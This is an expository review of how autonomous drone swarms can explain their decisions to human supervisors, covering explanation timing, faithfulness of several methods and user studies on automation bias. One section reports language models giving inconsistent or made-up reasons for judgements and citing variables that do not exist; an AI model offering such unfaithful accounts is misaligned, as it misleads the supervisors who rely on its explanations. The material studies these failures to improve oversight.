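Garlan also reports an experiment in which 99 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one for a given set of priorities. The robot was sometimes following different priorities. 49 people saw a comparison with an alternative route, and 50 saw only the chosen route and its expected results. The comparison multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval about 2 to 7). (The wording in the slides is "3.8 times more likely", but the type of regression named there gives odds.) It also raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a five-point scale.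 Without the comparison, people tended to agree with the robot, which is a problem when its priorities differ from theirs. The experiment used routes for a single robot, so it doesn't show whether anyone could use such comparisons while supervising four drones.

A person can tell the software which alternative they have in mind. In the interactive version of Garlan's method, the user asks "why not this route?" and the planner works out a new plan that includes it. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a summary of the same group's research on computer security, describes a tool that answers "why", "why not" and "what if" questions about possible defences. A drone supervisor might ask why the second drone didn't go after the object, but probably not while the drone is still flying away.

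### When the reason lies between the drones

In a swarm, no single drone's behavior may explain a problem. Suppose the radio links across the valley fail for two minutes. Each drone keeps using an old map of what the others have searched, and all four head for the same patch by the stream, leaving the upper slopes empty. Each drone's explanation would be "flying to the nearest unsearched ground", which is correct according to its map. The supervisor could read all four explanations without learning why no drone is searching the upper slopes. A useful explanation would cover the whole group, in this case that the drones have been using different maps since the links failed.

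No program contained a plan to leave the slopes empty, so software that explains plans would have no plan to explain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that some transparency tools alone may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour.

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn surveyed 26 experts online for *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* to find out what explanations of swarms should cover. About half were researchers or lecturers, and the rest were PhD students or worked in industry. Sixteen had one to five years of experience with swarms.

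The survey described a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane and advising where to send rescue vehicles. It then presented two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on the way to its destination. In the other, it failed to find all the casualties in the search area. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the fault. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up:

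| Category | Explanations | Debugging questions | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | The drones could not agree on some features of a casualty |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | The swarm is trying to avoid obstacles |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Conditions in the area are limiting the links between drones |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | The casualty is out of range of the sensors |
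| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Another group of drones should have detected this casualty |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | The swarm has not had enough training in this environment |

More than half of the questions were about consensus or path planning. On consensus, the experts asked how many robots had detected the casualties, which features the robots agreed on, and whether one opinion was becoming dominant. On scheduling, they often asked for comparisons, such as why one group of robots was better for a task than another, or what would happen if the groups swapped tasks.

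Communication and hardware make up 35% of the explanations but only 19% of the questions. The experts often blamed a poor link or a weak sensor but seldom asked about one. If supervisors behave similarly, a display that only answers questions will omit some commonly suspected causes, so the software should report a lost link or a failing sensor without being asked. The counts are small, though, and are of mentions, not people, so one talkative participant could have contributed several.

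The same apparent failure can also call for different responses, depending on its cause. For the stopped swarm, the experts suggested that the drones might be charging their batteries as planned, avoiding obstacles, or waiting for slower members. If they are charging, the supervisor should leave them alone. If an obstacle is blocking them, they may need a new route, and if they are waiting for one slow drone, the supervisor could send the others ahead. Telling the supervisor only that the swarm has stopped doesn't help them choose between these responses.

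#### Experts are not supervisors

Naiseh and colleagues asked people who study and build swarms, and acknowledge that the results reflect only these experts' views. Some answers sound more like an engineer's than a mission supervisor's. One expert wanted to know the "response threshold function", which in swarm robotics is a rule for when a robot takes on a task, while a rescue worker would more likely ask whether to send the ground team.

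The frequencies reflect what swarm experts thought of when they read about two imaginary failures, not how often real swarms fail for each reason or which explanations help a supervisor most. The survey also excluded groups of robots with explicit individual and group plans. In the valley, where a central service handles some of the coordination, consensus might matter less and scheduling more.

The experts' accounts of the difficulties may carry over better, since producing explanations is part of their own work. They named three:

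- Reading takes time and attention. One expert pointed out that an explanation in an emergency might distract the operator and delay the reaction.
- More drones mean more information, most of it irrelevant to any one user. Two experts described the growth as exponential or the cost as extreme, though neither gave measurements. Another wanted tools that summarise the swarm's decision. In a study that Naiseh and colleagues cite, people preferred filtered explanations to detailed ones from each agent.
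- The explanation may be wrong because the information behind it is missing or out of date. Limited bandwidth makes this more likely in a swarm, as some drones' reports arrive late or not at all.

One expert suggested measuring how sound an explanation is before displaying it, and another suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the state of the swarm. But a supervisor may take a missing explanation as good news, just as they may when a drone sends no report. It seems safer to show how old the information is, as in "last report 90 seconds ago".

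### When silence is better

*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost. The content is the information it gives, and the effect is what it changes for the person, such as how well they can judge the system's decision. The cost includes the delay while the person takes in the explanation and the chance that they then make a bad judgement. The software uses a probabilistic model to calculate whether an explanation would improve the overall result, and gives one only if it would.

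A companion paper by Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, applies similar reasoning to a news website under an attack that floods it with traffic. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, evaluate the approach on an industrial control system. Neither application involves drones, but a simplified version of the calculation is easy to apply to the valley. It extends the calling rule:

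Explain if (1 − p) × (h₁ − h₀) × L > t × a

As before, p is the drone's confidence that it is right, and L is the loss from an error. The share of errors that the supervisor catches is h₀ without the explanation and h₁ with it. Reading the explanation takes t seconds, and a is the loss for each second of the supervisor's attention. For simplicity, the formula leaves out correct decisions that the explanation leads the supervisor to overturn.

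Suppose a drone has a 30% chance of being wrong about a sighting, and each uncaught error loses 100 points. The supervisor catches 40% of errors with an alert alone and 80% with a picture added. The picture saves an average of 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.40) × 100 = 12 points. If examining it takes five seconds and each second loses one point, the picture is worth showing because it saves more than the 5 points lost.

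With other numbers, silence is better:

- The decision is almost certainly right. When a drone turns round at the end of its strip, the chance of an error may be 1%. Even if an explanation helped as much as the picture does, it would save only 0.4 points and use 5.
- The supervisor is busy with something worse. If another drone is close to a power line and each second of attention is worth three points, looking at the picture uses 15 points to save 12. The picture should wait until the other drone is safe.
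- The explanation makes the supervisor less careful. If a confident message lowers the share of errors caught from 40% to 30%, it loses 3 points on average, before counting the time spent reading it.

Speed can also rule out an explanation, as when a drone swerves around a branch.

A long explanation can be worse than a short one for the same reason. Suppose a full page of flight data takes 20 seconds to read and raises the share of errors caught to 82%, from 80% with the picture. Compared with a bare alert, the page saves 12.6 points by catching more errors but loses 20 to reading time. The bare alert would therefore be better than the page, and the picture would be better than both.

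The numbers needed for this decision are hard to find. Garlan and Schmerl (2020) note in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* that the decision depends on the operator's capability as well as on what it takes to generate the explanation. An expert may spot the ball from a bare alert and a glance at the video, so the picture would add little. Designers would have to measure how often real supervisors catch errors with and without each kind of message.

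An explanation that isn't given during the flight can still be given afterwards. The National Academies describe a disagreement over timing. Some researchers want more information in real time, because systems that learn will change faster than people's understanding of them. Others would provide it in training and briefings beforehand or in a review afterwards, because of the workload during demanding missions. A review is clearly enough for the swerve around the branch, but for the ball it would come after the search had already lost the time.

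### One sighting, four messages

Suppose the third drone begins tracking the ball at 14:32 and its software reports 97% confidence that the object is a person. The shortest useful explanation pairs an event with an action:

> Drone 3: possible person detected → tracking

The supervisor can now tell that the software ordered the turn, which makes wind or a fault an unlikely cause. The supervisor can also decide whether to look more closely at the sighting, but can't tell from the message whether it is a hiker or a ball. Rejecting the sighting would require outside knowledge, such as that a member of the ground team is walking across that field.

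The next version adds evidence:

> Drone 3: possible person detected (97% confidence) → tracking
>
> Image from 14:32: a small, round object on short grass

The supervisor can use the image to override this one decision and send the drone back to its strip. If the image is blurred, they can order another pass. If this is the third time that afternoon the drone has tracked a ball, they can withdraw its permission to track without confirmation. When the image and the confidence figure conflict, as they do here, the supervisor should go by the image, because the figure comes from the same software that made the mistake.

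A third version adds full flight details:

For example, a supervisor might be told that drone 3 has detected a possible person, with 97% confidence, and is tracking it. The accompanying image, taken at 14:32, shows a small, round object on short grass. The drone is flying at a height of 18 m and a speed of 6 m/s, on a heading of 140°. Its battery is at 47%, which leaves 9 minutes of flight time, and the flight home takes 2 minutes. It has searched 60% of its strip and needs 6 minutes to finish. Link strength is 84%, and the wind speed is 5 m/s.

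The new figures matter for taking manual control or making a new plan, but none of them helps to identify the ball. The supervisor also has to work out the answer to "What comes next?" from the list. Of the nine minutes left, the drone needs two to fly home and six to finish the strip, so it can spend one minute on the object. Chen and colleagues suggest that software can reduce workload by calculating such projections for the operator. The message "Can track for one more minute and still finish the strip" would replace four of the figures.

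The last version covers the whole swarm:

> Drone 3 is tracking a possible person (97% confidence, image attached). No other drone has had a view of the object. Drones 1 and 2 are searching. Drone 4 last reported 90 seconds ago. At 14:33, drone 2 will take over the rest of strip 3. The search will then end four minutes late. You have until 14:33 to confirm or reject the sighting.

Only this version lets the supervisor work out whether they need to do anything. They can decide whether the new division of work is acceptable, whether drone 4 needs attention first, and how long the decision about the object can wait.

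The sentence about the other drones' view keeps supervisors from misjudging how far the drones agree. Without it, a supervisor could read "one of four drones detects a person" as a three-to-one vote against the sighting, when the other three have not seen the object at all. Conversely, if the other drones have only accepted the third drone's report, "four drones agree" still rests on one camera and one misread picture. An explanation that gives the number of drones that agree should therefore also give the number that checked with their own cameras.

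The swarm message also takes longer to take in than anything except the list of flight data, and the supervisor has only a minute. The software could show the image and the deadline first and put the rest beside the map. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends explanations that are selective, arrive just in time and suit the recipient's role. On a team like the one that ran 174 vehicles, the late report from drone 4 would go to the engineer who looks after individual vehicles, while the operator dealt with the ball.

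## How is an explanation produced, and does it give the real reason?

When the screen shows "possible person detected → tracking", the supervisor assumes that the detection made the drone turn. If it did, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. This is true even though the object is a ball, and the explanation helps the supervisor find the mistake. But suppose the drone turned to avoid a power line, and a separate program that writes the messages detected something round in the picture and displayed that as the reason. The supervisor would reject the sighting and send the drone back towards the line.

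### Reading the reason from the control program

Many robots follow a state machine, which is a set of modes, such as "searching" and "tracking", with a condition for each switch between them. When a condition becomes true, the robot changes mode, and the software can log and display that condition as the explanation. This takes almost no computation, and the explanation gives the real reason because the logged condition caused the switch.

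A behaviour tree arranges such conditions and actions in a hierarchy, which the software works through repeatedly from left to right. For example, a search drone's tree might send it home if its battery is below 20%. Otherwise, the drone tracks an object if the camera software is more than 90% confident that the object is a person and the supervisor has permitted tracking. If neither applies, the drone searches its strip.

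Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe a way to answer questions of the form "why A and not B?":

1. While the robot works, the software saves snapshots of the tree and of the variables it uses, such as the battery level.
2. The software combines the tree with engineers' knowledge of how the variables affect one another. The result is a causal model, a map of what influences what.
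3. It takes each variable that could have influenced the decision, changes its value in the model and works out what the robot would have done.
4. If the change leads to B, the variable's real value counts as a reason. If no single change does, the software tries two at a time, and so on.

Suppose the supervisor asks why drone 3 is tracking instead of searching. In the model, lowering the battery to 15% makes the drone return home, not search, so the battery level is not a reason for tracking instead of searching. Lowering the confidence from 97% to 80% makes the drone search, and so does withdrawing its permission to track. The high confidence and the permission are both real reasons, but the supervisor can change only the permission.

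Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable at the start of a simulated run and checking whether the method identified that variable when the robot's behaviour changed. It did so in all 687 such runs with random trees, and in all 196 with a larger tree for a robot that leads memory exercises. With the larger tree, an answer took half a second on average and at most 1.3 seconds. The answers contained about ten alternative explanations on average and as many as 37. Some were far too long for a busy supervisor, so there needs to be a way to choose among the explanations.

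The method's explanations are only as accurate as its causal model. If the engineers leave out the fact that wind drains the battery, the method can't identify wind as the reason a drone went home. It also assumes that the robot always does the same thing in the same situation. In the ball example, the main limit is that the explanation covers only what is in the tree. "Confidence was 97%" is the real reason for the turn, but the tree contains nothing about why a neural network mistook a ball for a person, so the supervisor still needs the picture.

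### Routes that a person can check by eye

A supervisor who approves a plan may want to know whether the drones will collide. On a map that shows every route as a line, many lines cross. A crossing is harmless if the drones pass it at different times, but the map doesn't show when they pass. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) splits the plan into a series of pictures, each covering a stretch of time in which no two routes touch. The supervisor then only has to check that no lines cross within any picture.

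The software starts at the beginning of the plan and adds one time step at a time to the first picture. When a robot reaches a place that another robot has visited in the same picture, the software ends that picture just before that step and starts a new one. If drone 1 crosses a bridge in minute two and drone 2 crosses it in minute five, the two crossings appear in different pictures. This procedure produces the fewest possible pictures for a given plan.

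A crowded plan may still need too many pictures, so Kottinger and colleagues also built planners that look for routes needing only a few. Such routes are hard to compute even for two robots, and some of the planners almost always ran out of time on larger maps. The fastest planner treats every place a robot visits during a picture as closed to the other robots for that whole picture. With 30 simulated robots on a 33-by-33 grid, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6 and ran in about the same time as an ordinary planner. But the robots took longer routes, which is a drawback for a drone that can fly for only 15 minutes.

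The pictures are faithful to the plan because the software draws them directly from it. They show that the planned routes avoid collisions, but not why drone 3 got the northern strip. They also can't show what happens in flight. If a headwind delays drone 1 by three minutes, it will reach the bridge at the same time as drone 2, but the pictures will still show no collision.

Height is another difficulty. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020), an earlier version for continuous movement, projected the routes onto a flat plane, so a drone flying 40 metres above another would appear to cross its path. These false crossings err on the side of safety, but they add pictures to the explanation. Kottinger and colleagues did not test the pictures on supervisors. They rely on a survey of experts and on research showing that the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision.

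### Forecasting with a Markov chain

Software can answer "what comes next?" using a Markov chain, which lists the possible situations, or states, and the chance of moving from each one to the others. These chances depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. In an example from *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a robot passes four waypoints, and its mission ends in success, in a forbidden zone, with a low battery, or with an emergency retrieval. Checking software can calculate the probability of each ending across all possible runs instead of simulating a sample of them.

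In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) used such a model while people supervised a simulated swarm delivering parcels. Their chain runs in continuous time, so each move between states has a rate, such as one delivery a minute. The simulator sends the current state of the mission to the model, which calculates the probability that the swarm will have finished by various times. The screen shows the time at which this probability reaches 99%, because Abioye and colleagues thought people might find the probability itself hard to interpret. It also shows how adding or removing a drone would change the estimate.

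A much smaller chain is enough to see how the calculation works. Suppose three strips of the valley remain, and the four drones together finish an average of one strip a minute. The states are three strips left, two, one and none. If r is the rate per minute, the probability that the swarm has finished by time t is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the probability that the swarm has finished zero, one or two strips. P is 58% after three minutes (the average time needed), 94% after six minutes and 99% after 8.4 minutes. The screen would therefore show 8.4 minutes, almost three times the average. If a fifth drone raised the rate from 1 to 1.25 strips a minute, the displayed time would fall to 6.7 minutes.

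The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In this simple chain, an almost finished strip is no more likely to be completed in the next second than one the drones have just begun. Abioye and colleagues make the delays more realistic with an Erlang distribution, which treats one delay as several shorter stages in a row. Treating each strip in the valley as ten equal stages reduces the 99% time from 8.4 minutes to 4.4. Only a comparison with real flights could show which figure is more accurate.

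A forecast gives no reason for a decision, so the useful test is whether it comes true. If the model is good, about 99% of missions will finish within the time for which it predicts a 99% chance of completion. Abioye and colleagues removed random drone failures from their model to make the task less stressful for participants, but engineers would need to put them back to model a real swarm. Adding detail makes the calculation larger, and even a model of a single drone inspecting a wind farm, in *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019), typically had about 100,000 states.

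Flight conditions may also differ from those engineers used to build the forecast. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) allows for this by adding a margin to a trained predictor's forecasts. It tested this on a simulated swarm whose reference speed differed only slightly from the training data (5.9 instead of 6).

### Explaining behaviour that drones have learned

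In reinforcement learning, drones try actions in simulation and receive rewards until their neural networks choose well. Nobody writes a condition such as "track if confidence is above 90%", so there is none to log. One alternative is to look for patterns in what the trained drones do over many runs.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use such patterns to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they aren't doing it, and what they do next. Their method suits robots that act separately and share no clock. Suppose the logs from one run in the valley show that:

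- drone 2 searched the wood, then confirmed a sighting together with drone 4
- drone 4 searched the stream bank, then confirmed that sighting with drone 2
- drone 1 searched the trail.

The software merges these logs into a diagram, with an arrow between two events wherever their order is certain. Arrows lead from the wood and the bank to the confirmation, but not from the trail, because drone 1 may have finished before or after the other two confirmed the sighting. The software repeats this for many simulated runs, then looks for the shortest logical rule that separates the moments when drones 2 and 4 confirm a sighting from all other moments. A template turns the rule into a sentence: "Drone 2 must finish the wood and drone 4 must finish the bank. Drone 1 may need to finish the trail."

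To ask a "why not" question, the supervisor describes the present situation, and the software looks for the missing conditions. If only drone 2 has finished, the answer is that drone 4 must finish the bank first.

The method produced explanations in under a second with up to nine simulated robots and 19 tasks. In a search-and-rescue task with nine robots, its explanations contained 11 conditions, two of them uncertain. A simpler method that explained each robot separately and merged the results gave 54 conditions. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, however, the new method gave 153 conditions, all of them uncertain.

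Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram includes every robot's full list of tasks in the right order. The diagram is therefore a faithful record of what happened, but it doesn't identify what in the neural networks caused the robots' behavior. If drone 2 always searches the wood first because the wood is nearby, the explanation will be that it "must" search the wood before confirming a sighting, even if it could confirm one without doing so.

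*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that answers from earlier work of this kind describe likely paths rather than a particular run. It still treats them as reliable because the software derives them directly from the module that produces the behaviour. That judgement seems too generous if the supervisor wants to know why drone 2 has just turned.

### When a language model writes the account

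A language model can take logs, pictures and a question in ordinary words and return a readable answer. It can respond to almost any question, but it will usually give a reason even when it lacks the information to find the real one.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in its description of CAIRN, the system that scores clues and decides whether to call a person. An AI-generated picture shows a damaged blue bicycle wedged between rocks. The missing cyclist was riding a red one. The researchers asked a model twice whether the bicycle was relevant. It answered once that it was, because the damage suggested an accident, and once that it wasn't, because the colour and the thin tyres didn't match.

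Both answers read well, and a supervisor who received only the wrong one would have little reason to doubt it. Since the picture and the question were the same, neither reason can fully explain the judgement it came with. The difference probably came partly from chance in how the model chooses its words, which neither answer mentions.

One example can't show how often this happens. In CAIRN, the stated reason matters even if it didn't produce the judgement, because the system passes it to the next step, where the model works out what the clue means for the search. Asking the same question several times would reveal this kind of inconsistency, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

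#### Testing the stated reason

Love and colleagues compared their behaviour-tree method with two language models that had the same information, including the tree, the full log and examples of correct explanations. Phi-4, the smaller model, named the true cause in 6% of runs when allowed one reason and 20% when allowed several. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 named it in 45% and 53%. In most of its answers, Phi-4 also cited variables that didn't exist.

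The comparison partly favored the tree method, which could list dozens of explanations and still score a success. Both language models are also much smaller and older than today's leading ones, which would probably do better. The result is most useful as a warning that a model can have all the relevant information and still name the wrong cause.

In the bicycle example, the language model made the judgement itself, so there is no tree to compare its reason with. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which a second model reads the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the first will answer a changed question. A faithful explanation should make that prediction easier. For example, a model that rejected the bicycle because of its colour and thin tyres should accept a red one with thick tyres. If it rejects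 that one too, something else influenced the first answer. Designers could run such tests on stored pictures before a mission.

#### Giving the model something to check

A language model can also run tests before it explains a behaviour. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a simulator. If a user asks why a car changed lanes, the model can remove another car from the simulation or make it behave differently, then check whether the first car still changes lanes. It can do this for up to ten rounds before writing its answer. In the valley, the equivalent would be to remove the ball and check whether drone 3 stays on its strip.

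In a test of five language models on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles, access to a simulator raised the average correctness score by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. But another language model gave the scores. When it used the explanations to predict a car's next action, its predictions improved with explanations from two of the models and got worse with those from the other three. With so few scenes, some of these differences may be due to chance. The explanations also depend on how closely the simulator matches the real vehicles, and the language model can still misreport the simulator's results.

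It is safer to let another method find the reason and use the language model only to word it. Love and colleagues suggest that a model could translate a user's question into the formal "why A and not B?" and then turn the result into a sentence. Software could check that every figure in the sentence appears in the log. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper on automating engineering and operations, describes a similar approach. People who review the system's decisions examine its data records, rule decisions and physics checks, not a language model's account of itself.

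Even the wording of an explanation may not require a language model. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from a template.

### Why four logs may not make one explanation

Suppose drones 1 and 2 have a wood and a stream bank to search. In 40% of runs, drone 1 searches the wood and drone 2 the bank. In another 40% they do the reverse, and in the remaining 20% both search the wood. Each drone therefore searches the wood in 60% of runs. An explanation based on their separate logs would be that drone 1 usually searches the wood and so does drone 2. Both statements are correct, but together they suggest that the drones usually search the wood together, which happens in only 20% of runs. Boggess and colleagues make the same criticism of displays that show each robot's most likely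 tasks side by side.

Separate logs can also make it hard to tell what caused what. If drone 2 turned south and drone 3 turned north at about the same time, either may have reacted to the other, or both to a third drone. If their clocks differ by a few seconds, it may be impossible to tell which turned first. A log of each drone's movements isn't enough to explain why all four drones crowded the stream after their radio links failed. Investigators would need to know which messages each drone had received and which version of the map it was using when it turned.

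With that information, they could replay the flight in simulation with the links restored. If the drones then spread out over the upper slopes, the lost links were part of the cause. They would have to run the replay many times, because a small change in one drone's path can alter what its neighbours do.

Some facts about a swarm don't appear in any single drone's log. Each drone might skip a tenth of its strip, which is acceptable for one drone, but if the skipped parts join up, the gap could be large enough for the swarm to miss the hiker. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds checks on the whole swarm to the checks on each vehicle. If reports are missing, the software gives the result as "unknown" instead of reporting no problems.

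### What late and missing messages do to the account

A drone flying at six metres a second travels 540 metres in 90 seconds. If drone 4's last report is 90 seconds old, the drone may be half a kilometre from the position it reported. "Drone 4 is searching strip 4" may therefore be wrong, while "Drone 4 was searching strip 4 at 14:31", which gives the time of the report, remains correct.

Delays can also make a reasonable decision look foolish. Suppose drone 2 flies to a stream that drone 1 has already searched, because drone 1's report hasn't reached drone 2. The supervisor's screen includes the report, so the flight looks like a waste of time. A faithful explanation has to use the information drone 2 had when it decided: "Flying to the stream because the drone's map, last updated at 14:28, shows it as unsearched." The supervisor can then see that updating drone 2's map would help more than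 giving it a new order.

If messages arrive out of order, the account may end with the wrong event. Drone 3 might report that it is tracking an object and then that it has resumed its search. If the first message arrives last, a screen that lists messages by arrival time will show the drone as still tracking. Listing them by event time avoids this. Numbering the messages also lets the software show when one is missing, such as when 41 and 43 arrive without 42.

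A missing message does the most harm when the explanation relies on something not having happened. "No other drone has detected a person" is justified only if all the others have reported. Missing messages can also make forecasts wrong. If drone 4 has crashed and the model still counts it, the simple chain for the valley will give a 99% time of 8.4 minutes, but the remaining three drones would need 11.2 minutes.

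### The methods compared

| Method | What it explains | Is it faithful? | Speed | Evidence with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree with a causal model | Why one drone did A and not B | Yes, if the causal model is complete, but it can't explain the vision software | Half a second on average for a large tree | None from Love and colleagues |
| Pictures of separate routes | Whether planned routes avoid collisions | Yes, to the plan, but the flight may differ | Splitting a plan is quick, but finding one that needs few pictures can be slow | None from Kottinger and colleagues |
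| Predictive formal model | When the swarm will probably finish | It gives a forecast, not a reason | Updates during the mission | A trial with 60 people by Abioye and colleagues |
| Patterns in learned behaviour | When drones do a task, why they aren't doing it and what comes next | Yes, to the order of events, but not necessarily to the cause | Under a second | Two studies, with 20 and 21 people, by Boggess and colleagues |
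| Language model alone | Almost anything | No guarantee | Averages of 2 to 24 seconds for two small models | Less understandable than templates in one study |
| Language model with a simulator | What would have happened otherwise | Better grounded, but the model can misreport the results | Up to ten rounds of simulation | None from Gyevnár and colleagues, who used a language model as judge |

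## Do explanations help a supervisor understand several drones at once?

A supervisor who receives two explanations within seconds of each other has to divide their attention between them, even when both are faithful. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested this situation in the study that included the ball. Viewers understood more with short explanations than with detailed ones, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

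### Four ways a display can mislead

Besides defining the three levels of situation awareness, Mica Endsley listed eight common design problems that damage it, and called them "demons". Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concentrate on four:

- Information overload: the screen holds more than the supervisor can process in time. Two drones turn at once, and each turn brings up a reason, a picture and a list of flight data.
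- An errant mental model: the supervisor has the wrong idea of what is happening, for instance after reading drone 2's message as drone 3's.
- Misplaced salience: colours, alarms and warnings draw the eye to the wrong thing. A routine turn flashes red while a failing radio link appears in small grey type.
- Attentional tunnelling: the supervisor fixes on one thing, such as the ball, and misses the rest.

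Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A large picture of the ball helps the supervisor correct a wrong idea of what the drone has found, but encourages them to focus too narrowly on the ball. Showing smaller pictures of everything reduces this tunnelling but adds to the overload.

### What the students could not follow

In the first version of the display, a label beside each drone named the event the drone had detected, such as mist. A separate box in the drone's colour gave its action, the reason for it and the resulting changes to its flight. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 final-year students from a course on drone software, who wrote down what they thought was happening. When several events occurred at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or verify all of them. No whole number out of 26 gives 83%, so the figure probably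 leaves some students out. The students already knew how such drones operate, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then made four changes:

- Information clustering put the video frames behind a decision into the explanation box. One student had complained that the relevant pieces were scattered across the screen.
- Uncertainty prioritisation reserved the detailed box for decisions in which the drone had low confidence. For the others, a coloured border around the drone's side panel showed that it was acting by itself.
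- Event-action pairs put what the drone had detected and what it was doing into one short label beside its position on the map.
- Failure avoidance added a blinking controller icon when a drone needed somebody to fly it by hand.

Uncertainty prioritisation probably saves the most reading, but it helps the supervisor least when a drone is confidently wrong. At 97% confidence, the drone chasing the ball would get a short label and a coloured border. The supervisor would have to find the ball in the video panel with no picture in the explanation to prompt them.

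### Five recorded missions

The main study used the revised display. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recruited crowd workers through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 78 of them. Each worker watched one of five recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. Each video froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and viewers then answered questions about the mission.

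| Mission | What the drones reported | Was it true? | Mission state perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | Mist and a person, with short explanations | Only the person | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4 | Mist and a person, with detailed explanations | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a change of route | Yes | 49% | 74 |

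The percentages are crowd workers' average scores on multiple-choice questions about the conditions, the drones' changes in speed and height, and whether their actions were justified. The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, without its question on physical effort.

When one drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. When there were two events, 64% of crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses if the explanations were short, compared with 48% if they were detailed. Most people noticed at least one event. In mission 3, 88% fully understood the sighting of the person, and in mission 4, 87% knew about the reported mist.

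The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. One expert had time to read the details for only one drone. A crowd worker, worried about a collision, checked the drones' heights on the map and never verified the mist. That looks like attentional tunnelling, although a real supervisor might reasonably make the same choice.

### Were the short explanations clearer?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced people's awareness. They don't report how many people watched each mission, but 78 people divided among five missions makes about 16 each. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference between 64% and 48%, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

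√(0.64 × 0.36/16 + 0.48 × 0.52/16) = √0.03 ≈ 0.17

The observed gap of 16 percentage points is therefore slightly less than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 points in favour of detailed explanations to 50 points in favour of short ones. The study would have needed about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment on choosing between uncrewed vehicles, reports a calculation that 73 people were needed to detect a small to medium effect of displaying extra information, with each person making 150 choices.

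Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's exclusions add to the doubt. Of the 109 workers who passed the initial screening, they excluded 31 for vague or irrelevant answers and three more for other reasons, which should leave 75 people, not the 78 reported. Someone who has lost track of two drones may well write a vague answer. If that happened more often in one mission than in another, the exclusions would distort the comparison.

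The two missions were also separate recordings, and the display shortened an explanation only when the drone was confident, so the missions differed in confidence as well as in the length of the explanations. Short explanations did not make the task feel easier. The median workload was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. In mission 5, 70% of viewers were aware of both drones' actions, more than in either of the missions with mist and a person. The kind of event may matter at least as much as the length of the explanation.

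The same seven experts watched both missions, so their answers give the conclusion some support. With short explanations, six knew what both drones were doing. With detailed ones, five found the person in the video but were unsure about the other event. The crowd workers' results are another hint that flight details go unread, because only 25% of them noticed in mission 4 that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 48% who supposedly understood both drones' actions, unless many people saw that the drone was following someone without noticing that its mode had changed.

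### Did the explanations make people too trusting?

Viewers perceived 62.5% of the mission state correctly when the single drone was right and 23% when it was wrong. Five of the seven experts accepted the false sighting in mission 1. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias.

To test whether explanations make people believe false sightings, researchers would have to show people the same false sighting with and without an explanation. If 70% accepted it with an explanation, the explanation would have done harm if only 40% accepted it without one, but helped if 90% did. Every mission in this study included explanations, so the results show that people often accepted false sightings, but not whether the explanations caused this. Even without an explanation, viewers might assume that a drone circling an object has found someone.

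Poor visibility could account for part of the low score. Crowd workers made 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video, ten of them about mission 1. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang counted each complaint only once per person, so if about 16 people watched that mission, more than half had trouble seeing what the drone had found. If they couldn't make out the object, they had little evidence that could contradict the drone's report, so accepting it wasn't necessarily automation bias.

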